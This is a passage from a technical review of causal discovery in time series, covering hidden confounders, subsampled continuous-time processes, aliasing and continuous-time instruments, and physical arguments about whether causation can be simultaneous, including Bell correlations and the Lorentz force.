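In *LUCID*, Fesanghary (2026) tries to correct for hidden causes rather than only warn of them. The correction depends on whether a hidden cause affects many variables or just a few. LUCID fits a VAR(1) and measures how much of the variation in the residuals the two strongest shared patterns explain. It compares this share with a threshold based on what random-matrix theory predicts for unrelated series. With 15 variables and 1,000 time points, the threshold is about 22%, whereas two patterns would explain about 13% if the residuals were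 exactly uncorrelated.

Below the threshold, LUCID runs an ordinary search and checks each arrow with a further regression test. Above it, LUCID keeps the lagged arrows from the search but rebuilds the same-time ones. It weakens the strongest shared patterns in the residuals, finds pairs that are still related, and keeps those whose connection is stronger than chance would produce. It then chooses a direction by comparing the correlation between $x$ and the next value of $y$ with the correlation between $y$ and the next value of $x$. Fesanghary calls this a heuristic. If $x$ affects $y$ within the step and $y$ does not depend on its own past values, the two correlations are equal and the rule gives no direction.

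In simulations covering ten kinds of hidden cause, with 50 data sets for each, LUCID had an average F1 score of about 0.60 for arrows with the right direction and lag. The best method without LUCID scored 0.41. LPCMCI scored 0.36 on the nine kinds it could handle within the memory limit, and the method of Rohekar and colleagues scored 0.13. The scoring puts those two methods at a disadvantage because it gives no credit for a bidirected edge that correctly marks a hidden cause. LUCID's advantage came mainly from drawing fewer false arrows. LUCID scored only 0.35 when strong hidden causes coexisted with many real same-time effects, the situation where the distinction matters most. It also needs many series. With only two, the two strongest patterns always explain everything, so the threshold test cannot detect a shared cause.

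*TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) tests how well ten methods work when 33 assumptions fail, using about 30 million runs. Two of the tests concern hidden causes. In one, hidden variables without memory affect several observed variables at the same step. In the other, the researchers simulate an extra variable that has lagged effects and can itself be influenced by other variables, then delete it from the data. Each test has five levels of severity, from a negligible problem to one that reduces a baseline method to chance performance, and uses 8,000 simulated series with five or seven variables.

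Averaged over all 33 kinds of failure, DYNOTEARS, which searches for the graph that best fits the data, had the lowest error for same-time arrows, at 0.52. VAR-LiNGAM had 0.69, while PCMCI+ and a faster relative of SVAR-FCI both had about 1.00. This ranking is little evidence of which method handles hidden causes best, because it covers many other problems and because the measure penalizes undirected edges so heavily that methods which leave a direction open cannot score below 1 in most settings. Most of the simulated noise also had the same variance for every variable, which is rare in real data and can help methods that minimize squared error find the causal direction.

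### Reconstructing the hidden variable

SVAR-FCI and LPCMCI allow for hidden causes without estimating them. If rain drives the flow of two rivers, a bidirected edge between them indicates that they share a cause, but not whether it rained on a particular day. *Neural Causal Information Extractor for Unobserved Causes* likewise separates methods that detect hidden causes from those that estimate their effects.

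Reconstructing a hidden cause usually requires observing many of its effects. In the first example, even if the analyst knows the whole model, the best estimate of the rain is a third of the sum of the two flows, which leaves a third of the rain's variance unexplained. With 20 such rivers, only about 5% remains unexplained. Hidden causes that affect many series are therefore easier to correct for. LUCID, for example, weakens their influence without trying to recover them exactly.

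*Causal discovery and inference* describes a version of the problem where the observed and hidden series together form a VAR, so hidden variables affect each other and the observed ones only after a delay. In *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) also let the hidden variables affect one another within the same time step. They prove that these variables can still be identified, except for their order and scales of measurement, if each has few direct causes and the way they depend on the past varies enough. Their method estimates the hidden variables with a neural network while favouring graphs with few arrows.

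The theory also requires the observations to determine the hidden variables exactly, as a video might determine the positions of a person's joints. Two river flows cannot determine three unknowns, namely the rain and two separate noise terms. The method therefore suits problems where a few hidden variables generate all the measurements, but not the question of whether one river affects another or both respond to the same storm. Li and colleagues tested it on simulated systems and on predicting human movement. They could check the recovered causes directly only in the simulations, because a model can predict movement well without having the right causal links between its hidden variables.

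## What changes when time is modelled as continuous

Nearly all the methods so far assume that causes act in steps of one fixed length, even if that length is unknown. Many processes have no natural step. Heat, for example, flows into a house continuously. A continuous-time model instead describes how fast each variable is changing, given the current values of its causes.

Let $x$ be the temperature of the outdoor air, $y$ that of a house, and $z$ that of a small pantry inside the house, each measured as a departure from its normal level. With time in hours, suppose that

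$$dx = -x\,dt + dW_1, \qquad dy = (x-y)\,dt + dW_2, \qquad dz = (y-z)\,dt + dW_3$$

The term multiplied by $dt$ is the drift, or expected rate of change. The house temperature drifts towards the outdoor temperature, and the pantry temperature drifts towards the house temperature. The $dW$ terms are independent Gaussian shocks, each with variance $dt$ over a short time $dt$. The third equation doesn't contain $x$, so the outdoor air affects the pantry only through the house.

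This system has no shortest lag. Warming the outdoor air at noon leaves the house's temperature unchanged at that instant but raises it slightly at every later moment, however soon. Huemer and Kovitz would count the change in the house's rate of warming as a simultaneous effect, but neither temperature affects the other at the same instant.

### From rates of change to readings

Someone who reads the three thermometers every $h$ hours gets data that follow a VAR(1) exactly. Chambers, McCrorie and Thornton (2018), in *Continuous Time Modelling Based on an Exact Discrete Time Representation*, derive it by solving the equations forward from one reading to the next. If the matrix $A$ contains the drift weights and $\Sigma$ the variances and covariances of the shocks per unit of time, then

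$$\mathbf{x}_{t+h} = e^{Ah}\,\mathbf{x}_t + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}, \qquad e^{Ah} = I + Ah + \frac{(Ah)^2}{2} + \frac{(Ah)^3}{6} + \cdots$$

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}) = \int_0^h e^{As}\,\Sigma\,e^{A's}\,ds$$

The powers of $A$ correspond to paths of one arrow, two arrows, three arrows and so on. When readings are $k$ steps apart in a discrete system, only paths of exactly $k$ arrows produce a directed edge. In continuous time, paths of every length contribute at once, so unless effects cancel, the readings have a directed edge wherever the original graph has a directed path. For the three temperatures,

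$$e^{Ah} = e^{-h}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0\\ h & 1 & 0\\ h^2/2 & h & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-left entry is the weight of the outdoor air in the next pantry reading. It is zero in $A$ but positive for every interval $h$.

| Hours between readings | Weight of $x$ in $y$, and of $y$ in $z$ | Weight of $x$ in $z$ | Correlation of the noise in $x$ and $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
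| 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

With readings two hours apart, the false direct effect is as large as the two real ones, and at four hours it is twice as large.

The last column shows apparent instantaneous causality, which comes from shocks between readings. For a short interval $h$ between readings, the correlation is about $h/2$, so it approaches zero as readings become more frequent, as Granger's explanation predicts. If a hidden influence shocked the air and the house at the same moment, the correlation would instead level off above zero.

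Similar errors occur in simulated recordings of the brain and body. Alexandre and Finc (2026), in *Directed Brain–Body Graphs Across Timescales*, simulated signals from differential equations and recorded each at the rate of a real sensor. Skin conductance affected one brain signal after half a second, and that signal affected a second one 20 milliseconds later. Breathing affected heart rate. A VAR that put all the signals on common time grids wrongly produced an arrow from heart rate to breathing in all 64 data sets. It also produced a direct arrow from skin conductance to the second brain signal in every data set where the brain sensors did not pick up each other's signals.

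Alexandre and Finc's method predicts each signal at a rate suited to its sensor, using the other signals' past samples as recorded. It made these two errors in 4% and 2% of data sets and found 92% of the true arrows, the same share as the VAR. When they interpolated every signal to 50 readings a second, the reversed arrow reappeared every time, probably because a value interpolated between two readings contains information from the later one.

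### Local independence

Under Granger's definition, one variable affects another if its past improves the forecast of the other at the next step. Continuous time has no next step, and the obvious replacement fails for variables that change without jumps. It would test whether the house's temperature at noon depends on the outdoor air's past, given the house's own temperature at all times before noon. Because the house's temperature is continuous, its values just before noon already determine its value at noon, and the outdoor record cannot add anything. By this definition, no variable would ever affect one whose path is continuous. Boeken and Mooij report that Didelez proposed this condition in 2008 as a probable equivalent of local independence, and that Christgau and colleagues pointed out the problem in 2023.

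Local independence instead concerns a variable's rate of change. Its definition splits the variable's movement into a predictable trend and unpredictable noise. The variable is locally independent of $x$, given a set of other histories, if adding the history of $x$ does not change the trend. Given the histories of all three temperatures, the trend of the pantry is $y - z$, so the pantry is locally independent of the outdoor air. The trend of the house is $x - y$, so the house depends locally on the outdoor air. If the house temperature were not recorded, the pantry would also depend locally on the outdoor air, because outdoor temperatures would help to estimate $y$. Local independence therefore depends on which variables are recorded, as Granger causality does.

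Another way to avoid the problem is to forecast a period of the future. Boeken and Mooij say $x$ does not globally Granger-cause $z$ if, at every moment, the past of $x$ is independent of the later path of $z$, given the past of the other variables. The outdoor temperature does globally Granger-cause the pantry temperature. Given all three histories up to noon, one extra degree outdoors at noon adds 0.18 degrees to the pantry forecast for one o'clock, but only 0.005 degrees to the forecast for six minutes past noon.

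In this system, local dependence corresponds to a direct arrow and global Granger causality to any directed path. Boeken and Mooij prove the result for global Granger causality in a broad class of systems, provided that the distribution is faithful and no two variables share a hidden source of noise. Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, also forecast a fixed time ahead, because a forecast zero seconds ahead has zero error whether or not it uses the other variable.

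Local independence has its own weakness, because it needs noise in the affected variable. If a variable follows a smooth path, its past reveals both its current value and its rate of change. In the earlier example of an insulated room, an exact record of the temperature already contains the rate of warming set by the heat flow, so the temperature is locally independent of the heat flow given its own past. A test of local independence would therefore miss the effect of the heat flow, even though the heat flow clearly causes the warming.

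### Graphs of whole paths

In the graphs that Boeken and Mooij published in July 2026, each node represents the whole trajectory of one variable, and an arrow from $x$ to $y$ means that the equation for $y$ contains $x$. These graphs often have cycles, which can make the usual rules for reading conditional independence off chains, forks and colliders fail. Boeken and Mooij prove that a weaker version of the rules holds for a large class of stochastic differential equations. In this version, conditioning on a variable doesn't block a path if the variable's arrows along that path lead only to variables in its own feedback group.

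They also show that the ordinary rules hold if the noise is Gaussian and added to each equation, as it is for the three temperatures. To prove this, they divide time into small steps, so that every arrow points forward in time and no cycle is possible. They then show that the distribution of the stepwise system approaches that of the continuous one.

Each variable's path can be split into pieces to represent events at particular times. A variable might have one node for its value at the start, one for its path up to a moment $t$, one for its value at $t$, and so on. The pieces make it possible to describe an intervention that lasts for only part of the time. Subsampling means keeping the nodes for the readings and removing those for the paths between them, while preserving the effects that pass through the removed paths.

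The running example is a network of genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. Three genes, lacI, tetR and cI, suppress one another in a ring, so their activity rises and falls in turn. tetR also controls a fourth gene, for the fluorescent protein GFP, which affects none of the others. If lacI is disabled for the first half of a simulation, the cycle stops and then starts again.

The lacI protein can influence GFP only through tetR, so the paths of lacI and GFP are independent given the whole path of tetR. Given only readings of tetR, the paths of lacI and GFP may be dependent, because the readings do not determine what tetR did in between, and readings of lacI contain some of that missing information.

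Suppose the temperatures in the example start from independent values, each with variance 1. Given the house's temperature throughout the two hours, the outdoor temperature at the start and the pantry temperature at the end are independent. Given only the house's temperature at the start and end, they have a correlation of 0.17. A search method that tested these readings would need an extra edge to account for that correlation.

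Readings taken too far apart can also miss a causal edge. Boeken and Mooij mention perfect adaptation, in which a variable responds to a cause and then returns exactly to its former level. The outflow from the bathtub described earlier does this when the drain is widened. If the next reading comes after the outflow has returned to its old rate, the readings show no effect of the drain.

The framework also clarifies what a same-time arrow can mean. In the split graph of the gene network, an arrow runs from the path of tetR over an interval to the path of GFP over the same interval. This arrow is correct, because each moment of the first path affects later moments of the second. Between readings at a single instant there is no such arrow. The noise that reached tetR before the reading has affected both proteins, so their readings share a bidirected edge. (The general framework does allow truly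 instantaneous effects, but this network has none.)

These results describe how subsampling affects a known system. Boeken and Mooij leave open how much of an unknown system one can recover from its readings. Their demonstration of causal discovery assumes a perfect test of independence between whole paths, which no finite set of readings can provide.

### Delays and the choice of sampling rate

In the temperature equations, present values determine present rates of change. Many real effects have a definite delay as well. Barnett and Seth consider equations without delays implausible for brain recordings, because signals take time to travel along nerve fibres. They let each rate of change depend on values at a whole range of earlier times:

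$$d\mathbf{x}(t) = \left(\int_0^\infty A(u)\,\mathbf{x}(t-u)\,du\right)dt + d\mathbf{W}(t)$$

Here $A(u)$ gives the strength of effects that take a time $u$. In an analysis of a two-variable system with one delay, Granger causality in the readings falls exponentially, though not always smoothly, as the sampling interval grows beyond the delay. A real effect is almost impossible to detect at some intervals, called black spots, and unusually easy to detect at others, so recording more often doesn't always help to detect it.

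*Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing* describes a simulation in which one signal varied smoothly and a second followed it after about 50 samples. The first signal accounted for 80% of the power in the second. Tests based on Granger causality could not reliably detect the effect when the model included fewer than 50 past steps. Transfer entropy, a related measure that does not assume linear effects, detected it only when the number of steps matched the delay.

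Keeping fewer readings can allow a model that looks back only a few steps to cover a long delay. With a five-step model and a delay of 50 samples, the researchers expected the best results from keeping between one reading in 10, which makes the delay five steps long, and one in 50, which makes it one step. The Granger test did work best in roughly that range. A five-step model of two series has only 10 weights per equation, compared with 100 for a 50-step model. However, nobody can calculate the right range without knowing the delay, and keeping fewer readings can create the false links described earlier. Newer search methods were also sensitive to how many readings were kept and how far back the model looked, and the best settings differed between methods.

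In signal processing, if a signal contains no frequencies above some limit, readings taken at more than twice that limit, a threshold called the Nyquist rate, are enough to reconstruct it exactly. The researchers would like a causal equivalent, a sampling rate above which causal inference is sure to work, but they do not know whether a good definition exists. One could base it on the highest frequency that a causal mechanism transmits, but some mechanisms transmit all high frequencies. Sampling below the Nyquist rate might also not harm causal conclusions, even if it distorts the signal.

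Random shocks make a sharp threshold even less likely. Barnett and Seth show that the power of processes like theirs falls only as the inverse square of the frequency, so it never reaches zero at any finite frequency. The table of temperatures has no threshold either. At intervals below two hours, the false weight shrinks steadily as readings become more frequent but never reaches zero.

### Recovering the rates from readings

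One advantage of a continuous-time model is that its parameters do not depend on the interval between readings. The VAR weights for the temperatures differ between one-hour and two-hour readings, and neither set shows that the outdoor air has no direct effect on the pantry. The drift matrix $A$ is the same for both intervals. An analyst estimates $A$ by finding the matrix whose exponential fits the readings. With hourly readings, the two real links alone imply a weight of $0.368^2/(2 \times 0.368) = 0.184$ from the outdoor air to the pantry. This is exactly the weight in the data, so the estimated direct effect is zero.

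McCrorie and Chambers (2006), in *Granger causality and the sampling of economic processes*, recommend this approach as a remedy for false Granger causality. They tested for causality between money and income using three kinds of discrete model, which imposed the restrictions from an underlying continuous model exactly, approximately or not at all, and concluded that imposing them exactly is important. According to *Temporal aggregation and structural inference in macroeconomics: a comment*, Christiano and Eichenbaum had already found that the usual evidence that money Granger-causes output seemed to disappear when they used a finer time interval.

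The exact model also depends on whether the variables are stocks or flows. For daily average temperatures, the matrix exponential alone would not be enough, because neighbouring averages share some of their noise. Chambers and colleagues describe how to derive the right model for stocks, flows or a mixture of the two.

But different drift matrices can produce the same readings. Take two systems, each with independent shocks of equal strength to both variables:

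$$\begin{aligned}\text{First:}\quad & dx = (-0.1x - 1.57y)\,dt + dW_1, & dy &= (1.57x - 0.1y)\,dt + dW_2\\ \text{Second:}\quad & dx = (-0.1x + 4.71y)\,dt + dW_1, & dy &= (-4.71x - 0.1y)\,dt + dW_2\end{aligned}$$

Apart from the shocks, the first pair spirals slowly inwards, making a quarter turn in each unit of time. The second makes a three-quarter turn in the opposite direction and ends up in the same place. Readings one unit apart have exactly the same distribution in both systems, yet raising $x$ pushes $y$ up in the first and down in the second. This ambiguity is called aliasing, and it can also make wheels in films seem to turn backwards.

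*Identifying Restrictions for Finite Parameter Continuous Time Models with Discrete Time Data* (Blevins, 2017) lists several ways to avoid aliasing. Aliasing does not arise if the readings are close enough together, but working out how close requires some knowledge of $A$. It also does not arise if the eigenvalues of $A are all real and different, which rules out this kind of rotation. In a linear system without feedback the eigenvalues are always real, so aliasing is mainly a problem for variables that affect each other.

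Readings at two different intervals can help too, but the ratio of the intervals must be irrational to rule out every system that differs from the true one only by extra full turns. Blevins reports a weaker condition, that one interval is not a whole multiple of the other, but this is not enough. Suppose the intervals are 1 and 1.5, and a second system makes two more full turns per unit of time than the first. It makes two extra turns in the shorter interval and three in the longer, so the two systems give the same readings at both intervals.

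The remaining option is to use prior knowledge. With three variables, knowing that one particular effect is absent is enough to identify almost every drift matrix. With more variables, the number of restrictions needed is about half the number of variables. This suits an economist whose theory rules out certain effects, but it is less useful to someone trying to find out which effects are absent. *The term structure of interest rates and the aliasing identification problem* shows that assuming rational expectations resolves the ambiguity in some models but not in others.

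The matrix exponential also assumes no delays. If the house responded to the outdoor air only after 20 minutes, fitting $A$ to hourly readings would give the wrong rates, and the weight from the outdoor air to the pantry might no longer match the chain. Modelling time as continuous removes the need to choose a step length, but an analyst still has to assume something about how quickly causes act.

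### Instruments in continuous time

A hidden common cause biases estimates of the drift just as it biases those from a VAR. Pennig, Kilbertus and Mogensen (2026), in *Instrumental Variables in Continuous-Time Stochastic Processes*, address this with an instrument that itself varies continuously. One of their examples is the effect of insulin on blood glucose in a person with type 2 diabetes. Digestion affects both but is not recorded, and the doses of injected insulin serve as the instrument.

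In continuous time, the requirement that an instrument affect the outcome only through the cause means that the doses are absent from the drift of glucose. The doses can still have nonzero weight in a VAR for the readings, because a dose has time to affect insulin, and insulin to affect glucose, before the next reading. In a numerical example, Pennig and colleagues use a drift matrix in which the instrument has no direct effect on the outcome. With readings one unit of time apart, the instrument's weight in the VAR equation for the outcome is 0.154. Instrument methods designed for discrete time assume that this weight is zero, so they give biased results.

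Their solution uses covariances over many different delays. Suppose for simplicity that the effects are linear. Let $C_{gd}(\tau)$ be the covariance between the dose $d$ now and glucose $g$ a time $\tau$ later, and $C_{id}(\tau)$ the same for insulin $i$. Then

$$C_{gd}(\tau) - C_{gd}(0) = \beta_{gg}\int_0^\tau C_{gd}(s)\,ds + \beta_{gi}\int_0^\tau C_{id}(s)\,ds$$

where $\beta_{gi}$ is the effect of insulin on the rate of change of glucose and $\beta_{gg}$ is the effect of glucose on itself. Digestion does not appear because it is unrelated to the doses. Each delay $\tau$ gives another equation, so two delays are usually enough to find the two unknowns.

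For the same reason, one instrument can identify the effects of several causes, whereas ordinary linear methods need at least one instrument for each. This requires that the instrument can move the causes and the outcome in enough different combinations over time. The requirement isn't met if insulin has no effect on glucose, since the doses then never move glucose. But $C_{gd}$ is then zero at every delay, and the equation still correctly gives $\beta_{gi} = 0$.

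As hidden confounding grew stronger in simulated linear systems, the new method's error stayed about the same, while the error of maximum likelihood, which ignored the hidden variable, kept growing. With a single instrument and four causes, the new method still had a lower average error than maximum likelihood, although its estimates varied more as the number of causes increased. For nonlinear effects, maximum likelihood was better when there was little or no confounding. In five runs, the new method also recovered the parameters of a simulated diabetes patient more accurately.

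This would be harder with a real patient, because people often inject insulin at mealtimes. The doses would then be related to digestion and therefore invalid as an instrument.

The timing of the readings also matters. The equation contains integrals over all delays from zero to $\tau$, and the proof that the effects are identifiable assumes that the covariances at these delays are known. Pennig and colleagues estimate them from readings at irregular times, which give pairs of observations at many different delays. Readings at equal intervals give covariances only at whole multiples of the interval, so the analyst has to make assumptions about the rest.

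## Whether physics allows simultaneous causation

Relativity limits how quickly anything in one place can affect another place, so an effect in a different place from its cause can't be instantaneous. Relativity sets no such limit when the cause and effect are in the same place, and the dispute about simultaneous causation there is mostly about what counts as a cause.

### Newton's gravity and the speed of light

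Newton's theory of gravity has simultaneous effects across any distance. Two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ attract each other with the force

$$F(t) = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r(t)^2}$$

where $r(t)$ is the distance between them at that same time and $G$ is a constant. If something suddenly moved the Sun, its pull on the Earth would change at that moment, although sunlight takes more than eight minutes to arrive. In general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, the change would arrive no sooner than the light. Observations support this. In 2017, detectors recorded gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars about 130 million light-years away, and a satellite recorded gamma rays from the collision less than two seconds later.

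Relativity also makes the simultaneity of distant events depend on the observer's motion. Suppose two lamps are 300,000 kilometres (one light-second) apart and flash simultaneously for someone at rest between them. A traveller moving at half the speed of light towards the second lamp finds that it flashed 0.58 seconds before the first. For a traveller going the other way, the first lamp flashed earlier by the same amount. Observers can disagree about the order of any two events that light cannot connect. If light has time to get from one event to the other, all observers agree on the order.

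With instantaneous signals, people could also send messages into their own past. Suppose someone on Earth sends an instantaneous signal at noon to a spaceship that is one light-second away and receding at half the speed of light. If the crew's reply is instantaneous by the ship's standard of simultaneity, it reaches Earth half a second before noon.

This argument assumes that instantaneous signals would work the same way for all observers. If they were instantaneous only in one special frame of reference (the viewpoint of observers who share the same motion), the reply would arrive at noon. Huemer and Kovitz add that the lack of an objective order rules out faster-than-light influences only if causes cannot come after their effects. *Causal Trade-Offs in Superluminal Extensions of Relativity* (2026) examines the further assumption that no observer moves faster than light. Without this assumption,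 preventing faster-than-light signals requires giving up something else, such as the experimenters' free choice or the principle that experimental results are the same in every frame.

A push travels through everyday objects at far below the speed of light, the limit set by relativity. Light crosses the length of a 15-centimetre pencil in 0.5 nanoseconds. A push travels along the grain at the speed of sound, nearly 4 kilometres a second, and takes roughly 40 microseconds, or 80,000 times as long. A perfectly rigid pencil would transmit the push without delay, but on the usual reading of relativity no material can be perfectly rigid. On that reading, Granger's claim that the true lag is never zero holds for any cause and effect in different places. For example, a trade in New York cannot affect a price in Chicago, about 1,150 kilometres away, in less than 3.8 milliseconds.

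### Equations that connect distant places at one time

Some equations of electromagnetism seem to break this limit. By Gauss's law, the total electric field passing out through a closed surface is proportional to the charge inside it at the same moment. If a charge at the centre of a sphere with a radius of one light-second vanished, the field at the sphere's surface would have to change at once.

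But charge is conserved, so it can leave the sphere only by crossing the surface, where it affects the field locally. If someone jerks the charge to a new position inside the sphere, the total through the surface stays the same, and the pattern of the field there begins to change about a second later. Gauss's law is a constraint, which means that it restricts the states that are possible at one time. Maxwell's other equations and the conservation of charge preserve it:

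$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\left(\nabla\cdot\mathbf{E} - \frac{\rho}{\varepsilon_0}\right) = 0$$

Here $\nabla\cdot\mathbf{E}$ measures how strongly the electric field spreads out from a point, $\rho$ is the charge density there, and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. If the difference in parentheses is zero everywhere at one moment, it stays zero, and nothing has to travel from the charge to the surface to keep it zero.

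Another apparent exception comes from potentials, which physicists use to calculate fields. Different potentials can give the same fields, and a choice among them is called a gauge. In the Coulomb gauge, the electric potential is

$$\phi(\mathbf{r},t) = \frac{1}{4\pi\varepsilon_0}\int \frac{\rho(\mathbf{r}',t)}{|\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}'|}\,d^3r'$$

In the Coulomb gauge, moving a charge on the Moon immediately changes the scalar potential $\phi$ on the Earth. However, the electric field also depends on the vector potential $\mathbf{A}$, through $\mathbf{E} = -\nabla\phi - \partial\mathbf{A}/\partial t$. The instantaneous parts of the two terms cancel, so changes in the field travel at the speed of light. In the Lorenz gauge, both potentials change only after the light-travel delay, and the fields are the same. Since only the fields exert forces on charges, the immediate change in the Coulomb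 potential is an artifact of the choice of gauge.

A distant field can even seem to follow its source without delay. The electric field of a positive charge moving at constant velocity points away from the charge's current position, not the earlier position from which light would now be arriving. But if the charge suddenly stops, the field a light-second away continues for about a second as if the charge were still moving. The charge's earlier position and velocity determine both its present position and the distant field, so they act as a common cause, much like a shock at a skipped reading.

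How electric forces cross space also depends on what the field is. Lange (2005), in *How Can Instantaneous Velocity Fulfill Its Causal Role?*, distinguishes two interpretations. The field may be a real thing that distant charges affect and that acts locally on other charges, or it may be only a summary of facts about the distant charges, in which case those charges act at a distance. Even on the second interpretation, the action is not simultaneous, because the summary has to use the earlier positions of moving charges.

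### Correlations between entangled particles

Quantum physics provides a harder case. Physicists can prepare two particles in a joint state, called an entangled state, and send them to distant laboratories. Alice chooses one of two measurements in one laboratory, and Bob does the same in the other. Each result is $+1$ or $-1$.

Suppose the particles' shared past fixed the results of all four possible measurements, $a_0$ and $a_1$ for Alice and $b_0$ and $b_1$ for Bob. For each pair of particles,

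$$a_0b_0 + a_0b_1 + a_1b_0 - a_1b_1 = a_0(b_0+b_1) + a_1(b_0-b_1)$$

One of the brackets on the right is always zero and the other is 2 or $-2$, so the average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. This is a version of Bell's inequality. The same limit holds if the shared past fixes only the probabilities of the results, provided that past is unrelated to the choice of measurements. Entangled particles can reach $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. *The operational no-signalling constraints and their implications* (2025) cites an experiment that violated a Bell inequality with electron spins 1.3 kilometres apart.

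Yet neither Alice nor Bob can use the particles to send a message. For particles that reach 2.83, Bob's results are $+1$ half the time whichever measurement Alice chooses. The two of them can see the correlation only by comparing their records.

Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, applied to quantum correlations the kind of search described in earlier sections for time series. An algorithm that allows for latent variables, much like FCI, returned a hidden common cause for the two results, the explanation that a violation of Bell's inequality rules out. The algorithm uses only independencies, which are the same whether or not the correlations are strong enough to violate the inequality.

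Their main theorem, published in 2015, concerns all causal models without cycles. Let $S$ and $T$ be Alice's and Bob's choices of measurement, and $A$ and $B$ their results. The choices are independent of each other, and each result is independent of the other person's choice. The theorem also assumes faithfulness, which physicists call the absence of fine-tuning. The proof then eliminates every alternative:

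1. $S$ is independent of $T$ and of $B$, and $T$ is independent of $A$. None of these pairs can have a direct effect or a common cause.
2. $A$ cannot affect $B$, because $A$ is related to $S$, and $S$ would then be related to $B$. For the same reason, $B$ cannot affect $A$.
3. Only a hidden common cause $\lambda$ of $A$ and $B$ remains, so

$$P(A,B \mid S,T) = \sum_\lambda P(A \mid S,\lambda)\,P(B \mid T,\lambda)\,P(\lambda)$$

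Probabilities of this form always satisfy Bell's inequality, but the observed correlations violate it. A causal model that reproduces these correlations must therefore contain an influence whose parameters have exactly the values that make it undetectable.

As a simplified example, suppose Alice's choice, 0 or 1, instantly reaches Bob's particle, and a hidden fair coin decides whether Bob's result is the same or the opposite. Because the coin is fair, Bob sees only random results, whatever Alice chooses. Any bias in the coin would let Alice send a message faster than light. If the coin favoured a match 51% of the time, and Alice made the same choice for 10,000 pairs of particles, Bob would get about 5,100 ones if she chose 1 and about 4,900 if she chose 0. By counting them, he could tell which she chose with about 98% reliability.

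Superdeterminism and retrocausality need similar tuning. In superdeterminism, hidden variables influence the experimenters' choices as well as the results. In retrocausality, the choices affect the particles' earlier states. Both would normally create a dependence between Alice's choice and Bob's result. In *Classical causal models for Bell and Kochen-Specker inequality violations require fine-tuning* (2017), Cavalcanti derived Bell inequalities from only the absence of both signalling and fine-tuning, without assuming that the choices are independent. Cavalcanti also found that certain experiments on a single quantum system require fine-tuning, so the need for it does not depend on distance. *Classical causal models cannot faithfully explain Bell nonlocality or Kochen-Specker contextuality* (2019) extended these results to any number of parties and measurements.

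### Replies to the fine-tuning argument

One reply is that a physical process could produce the exact balance. In the theory of de Broglie and Bohm, particles have definite positions, and a wave guides them. Alice's measurement can influence Bob's particle instantaneously in a special frame that no experiment reveals. In Antony Valentini's version, faster-than-light signals are impossible only because the particles have reached an equilibrium, much as the air in a closed room settles to an even temperature. Wood and Spekkens find this less objectionable than assuming the balance without explanation. But equilibrium is never perfect, so small deviations could in principle carry such signals. *Is a time symmetric interpretation of quantum theory possible without retrocausality?* (2016) likewise argues that such a balance has probably failed somewhere, perhaps just after the big bang. *The effect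 of time-dilation on Bell experiments in the retrocausal Brans model* (2019) suggests that a similar process could explain the balance in some retrocausal models but not others.

The balance could also come from a symmetry. *Are Retrocausal Accounts of Entanglement Unnaturally Fine-Tuned?* (2015) traces the tuning in one explicit model to a basic symmetry and notes that particle physicists accept the same kind of explanation for finely tuned masses. The strength of this explanation depends on whether there are other reasons to believe in the symmetry.

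*Quantum causal models, faithfulness and retrocausality* (2015) questions the faithfulness assumption. It discusses a proposal in which the balance is between particular values of the variables along a causal route, rather than between two routes. This describes how an influence could stay hidden, but anyone suspicious of an exact balance will still want to know why it is exact.

Other replies change the framework. *Bell Correlations as Selection Artefacts* (2023) attributes the correlations to selection, which works like conditioning on a collider. Wood and Spekkens themselves suggest replacing ordinary probability with a quantum version. A common cause could then produce the correlations without fine-tuning, but they say such a model must still be justified as a causal explanation.

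*Bell's go theorem* (Catani, van der Schaaf and Barbosa, 2026) changes the definition of a common cause. Alice and Bob can combine their measurements in four ways, but they can carry out only one combination on each pair of particles. The common cause consists of "records" instead of a plan that fixes all four results. Some records link two combinations that share a measurement, but none covers all four measurements, and the usual rules for adding probabilities can fail across combinations. The models reach 2.83 with only local causes. They can also reach 4, which entangled particles never do, so something else must explain the limit of 2.83. Catani and colleagues also have to assume the absence of signalling without explaining it, although they expect a later version to derive it.

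Hidden influences, if they exist, need not allow messages to the past. Grothus and Vilasini (2026) prove in *Impossibility of superluminal signalling rules out causal loops in conical spacetimes* that if space has two or more dimensions, a ban on faster-than-light signals also rules out every causal loop that experiments could detect. If space had only one dimension, some detectable loops would be possible even under the ban. Entanglement therefore leaves room for a hidden influence between distant places, but such an influence would be simultaneous only relative to some special frame.

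### Force and acceleration at a single place

If two events happen at the same place and time, all observers agree that they are simultaneous, so the argument about their order does not apply. Hansson Wahlberg reports that Mumford and Anjum rely on this. They accept the speed limit but hold that the causes and effects in their examples are in the same place, since the ice cube melts in the water and the colliding billiard balls touch. Hansson Wahlberg replies that the balls touch at most at their surfaces, and that the effect needs time to spread through each ball.

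A charged particle in a field is a better example. If it has charge $q$, mass $m$ and velocity $\mathbf{v}$, the electric field $\mathbf{E}$ and magnetic field $\mathbf{B}$ at its location exert the Lorentz force, and Newton's second law gives its acceleration:

$$\mathbf{F} = q(\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{B}), \qquad \mathbf{F} = m\mathbf{a}$$

In both equations, all the quantities are taken at the same time. If a charge 30 centimetres from the particle moves, the field at the particle changes about a nanosecond later, but that field acts on the particle without delay. Huemer and Kovitz use both equations as evidence for simultaneous causation.

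Lange also reads the second law causally, with the force at an instant causing the acceleration at that instant, accelerations over a period changing the velocity, and velocity changing the position. But this reading requires an account of velocity and acceleration at an instant. The standard definition of a rate of change makes the velocity at noon partly a fact about positions just after noon, so if that velocity helps cause those positions, they help cause themselves.

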